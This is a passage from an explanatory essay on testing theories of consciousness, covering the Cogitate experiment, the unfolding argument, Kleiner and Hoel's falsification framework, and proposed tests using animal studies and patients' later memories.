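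Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory took the results as evidence that the back of the cortex is enough for experience, and blamed the missing synchrony on the small number of electrodes. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace theorists have also published an interpretation. One of their complaints is that every picture was clearly visible, so the experiment couldn't separate conscious from unconscious processing, and much of the activity at the back of the brain might occur even if people saw nothing. Ferrante and colleagues reply that clear pictures make a failed prediction harder to excuse, because nobody can blame a weak signal. This defends the negative results well but does little to support the positive ones.

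In 2023, after the first results became public, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They argued that the experiment had tested predictions with little logical connection to the theory's core. Ferrante and colleagues partly agree. They say the mathematics of either theory is difficult to test directly, so they tested what each side believes about the human brain. A theorist could therefore change her mind about which brain areas matter and keep the rest of the theory. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness*, add that comparing theories is difficult partly because they set out to explain different things.

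Even a clear result in favor of one theory would have told us little about an octopus, which has neither a prefrontal cortex nor a human visual cortex. The experiment also relied on a bridging principle, as any such experiment does. To check that people had been conscious of the pictures they could ignore, the researchers ran a separate experiment with a surprise memory test.

### The same behaviour without the loops

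Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog argued in 2019 that some theories can't be tested by reports, however good the experiments. They call this the *unfolding argument*.

The argument relies on the fact that a feed-forward network can copy the behaviour of a network with loops. Suppose a lamp turns on or off each time someone presses a button. A single switch can control the lamp if the switch's output feeds back into it, storing whether the lamp was on.

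| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button pressed? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lamp | On | On | Off | On |

We can get the same result with four switches in a row. Each switch handles one second and passes its result to the next, and no signal goes back. An hour would require 3,600 switches, which is possible but inconvenient. A brain "unfolded" in this way would be enormous.

The argument then goes as follows.

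1. Researchers find out what a subject experiences from reports and other behaviour.
2. For any network with loops, there could be a feed-forward network that behaves in exactly the same way.
3. So no report could reveal a difference in experience between the two.
4. Integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory imply that there is one.

Doerig and his co-authors conclude that these theories are either false or beyond the reach of science. They are false if we believe the unfolded copy's reports about its experiences, and if we don't, we have no way to check what the theories imply about the copy. Looking inside to see which of the two systems has loops doesn't help, because we are trying to find out whether loops matter to experience.

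Tononi and Koch accept the second step, so the disagreement is about whether anything could justify their belief that the copy feels nothing, not about what the copy would do.

### Kleiner and Hoel's generalization

Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel showed in *Falsification and Consciousness* (2021) that the problem isn't limited to theories about loops. They describe an experiment as a comparison between the theory's *prediction* of what the subject experiences, usually based on data about the brain, and the experimenter's *inference* about the same experience, usually based on a report. If the two disagree, the theory has failed.

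Suppose we can change a system's insides so that the theory's prediction about its experience changes but its report doesn't. What we infer from the report then stays the same, so the prediction must conflict with the inference for at least one version of the system, and the theory fails there. The unfolded brain is one example, and a computer program that gives the same answers as a person is another. A workspace theorist who says that the unfolded copy has no workspace faces the same problem as Tononi and Koch.

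A theory can avoid this by basing its predictions on the same behaviour as the inferences. According to a simple behaviourist theory, for example, a system is conscious of red whenever it says that it sees red. The prediction and the inference then always match, so no experiment can test the theory. Kleiner and Hoel think a theory can be tested only if its predictions and inferences depend on each other partly, but not completely.

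The lack of reports is a difficulty for anyone who defines consciousness by experience and wants to use a theory to determine who has it. A definition by responsiveness avoids the difficulty, but only because it makes unresponsive people unconscious by definition, so calling them unconscious can't be a mistake.

### Replies to the unfolding argument

Some defenders of integrated information theory reject the first step. Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun replied in 2020 that researchers learn about experience from their own as well as from other people's behaviour, and that the theory starts from the features of their own. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig answered in 2022 that this doesn't help, because the unfolded copy would describe the same features and defend the same axioms. They asked why our words should count as evidence if the copy's don't.

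A defender can say that my own experience is evidence for me whether or not a copy would say the same things. That seems true, but my experience shows only that I am conscious, not that loops in my brain make me conscious.

Another reply is that nobody has ever encountered an unfolded brain. Everyone in our experiments has a brain with loops, and researchers can interfere with those loops. If a mask or a magnetic pulse disrupts the signals that run backwards and people then say they saw nothing, that is evidence that the loops matter in people. A theory that predicts many such results correctly might deserve our trust in cases we can't check, just as astronomers trust physics about the insides of stars.

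This is a good answer to the charge that such theories are unscientific. The Cogitate experiment could have supported integrated information theory or counted against it, and in one respect it counted against it. But the astronomer's case is easier, because the same physics explains things we can observe, such as a star's light, and different claims about the star's inside would usually predict different observations. In a human brain, loops always occur together with their functions, such as keeping information available for longer. If people stop seeing a picture when we disrupt the loops, we can't tell whether they needed the loops themselves or only that function. This is the same as Block's problem about Commander Data, with loops in place of oscillations.

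So the unfolding argument is weaker than claimed for people, very strong for the copy, and somewhere in between for real animals. A bee's brain has loops, so no theorist has to explain a bee without them. But theorists who agree about every experiment on people can still disagree about which features of human brains matter in a bee, and no report from the bee will settle the disagreement.

### What would count as progress

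Since no single experiment can break the circle, the most useful evidence comes from tests that could go wrong for different reasons. If a vegetative patient has a high complexity index, follows commands on EEG and uses nearly as much energy in her cortex as a healthy person, we have a much better reason to think that she is conscious than if she had passed only one of these tests. So far, the agreement between tests has been disappointing. In Bodien's large study of command-following, fMRI and EEG often disagreed, and until researchers know why, they can't claim that the two have found the same thing.

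Failed predictions are also progress if theorists have said in advance what would count as failure. Workspace theory is now harder to defend in the form that requires a burst of prefrontal activity at every change in experience, and its defenders have to say what would replace that requirement. They learn little if they drop the requirement whenever it fails, but much more if the revised theory makes a new prediction that surprises everyone else and turns out to be true. Ferrante and colleagues would also like an agreed way to weigh such results, because at present each side can decide for itself which failures matter most.

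*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. In animals, researchers can record from single neurons across more of the brain and switch off particular connections, which is rarely possible in people. They will still need a bridging principle for mice, as Logothetis did for monkeys. But the experiments could show whether the theories' predictions hold outside human brains. If they don't, the theories would be a poor guide to other animals.

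The most direct check for patients is to wait for some of them to recover. Casarotto's team reported that six of eight vegetative patients with a high index later showed signs of consciousness. In Moscow, only one of three such patients did. Sinitsyn and colleagues point out that the numbers are too small to show a real difference. They also had no follow-up information on vegetative patients with a low index, so they couldn't compare recovery between the two groups. Recovery doesn't show that a patient was having experiences on the day of the test, only that she became responsive later. The index might predict recovery because it measures how healthy the cortex is.

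A better test would use what patients remember. Doctors could record the index and, on the same day, play a particular piece of music or have a visitor tell an unusual story. If the patient recovers, someone who doesn't know her score could ask which music and stories she remembers, including some that were never presented to her. If patients with high scores often recognized the right ones and described hearing them, while patients with low scores didn't, that would be good evidence for the index in the patients for whom doctors need it. Recognition alone wouldn't be enough, because people can retain traces of things they never consciously heard. And a patient who remembers nothing may still have heard what was played or said, as some of the surgical patients with a free forearm did.
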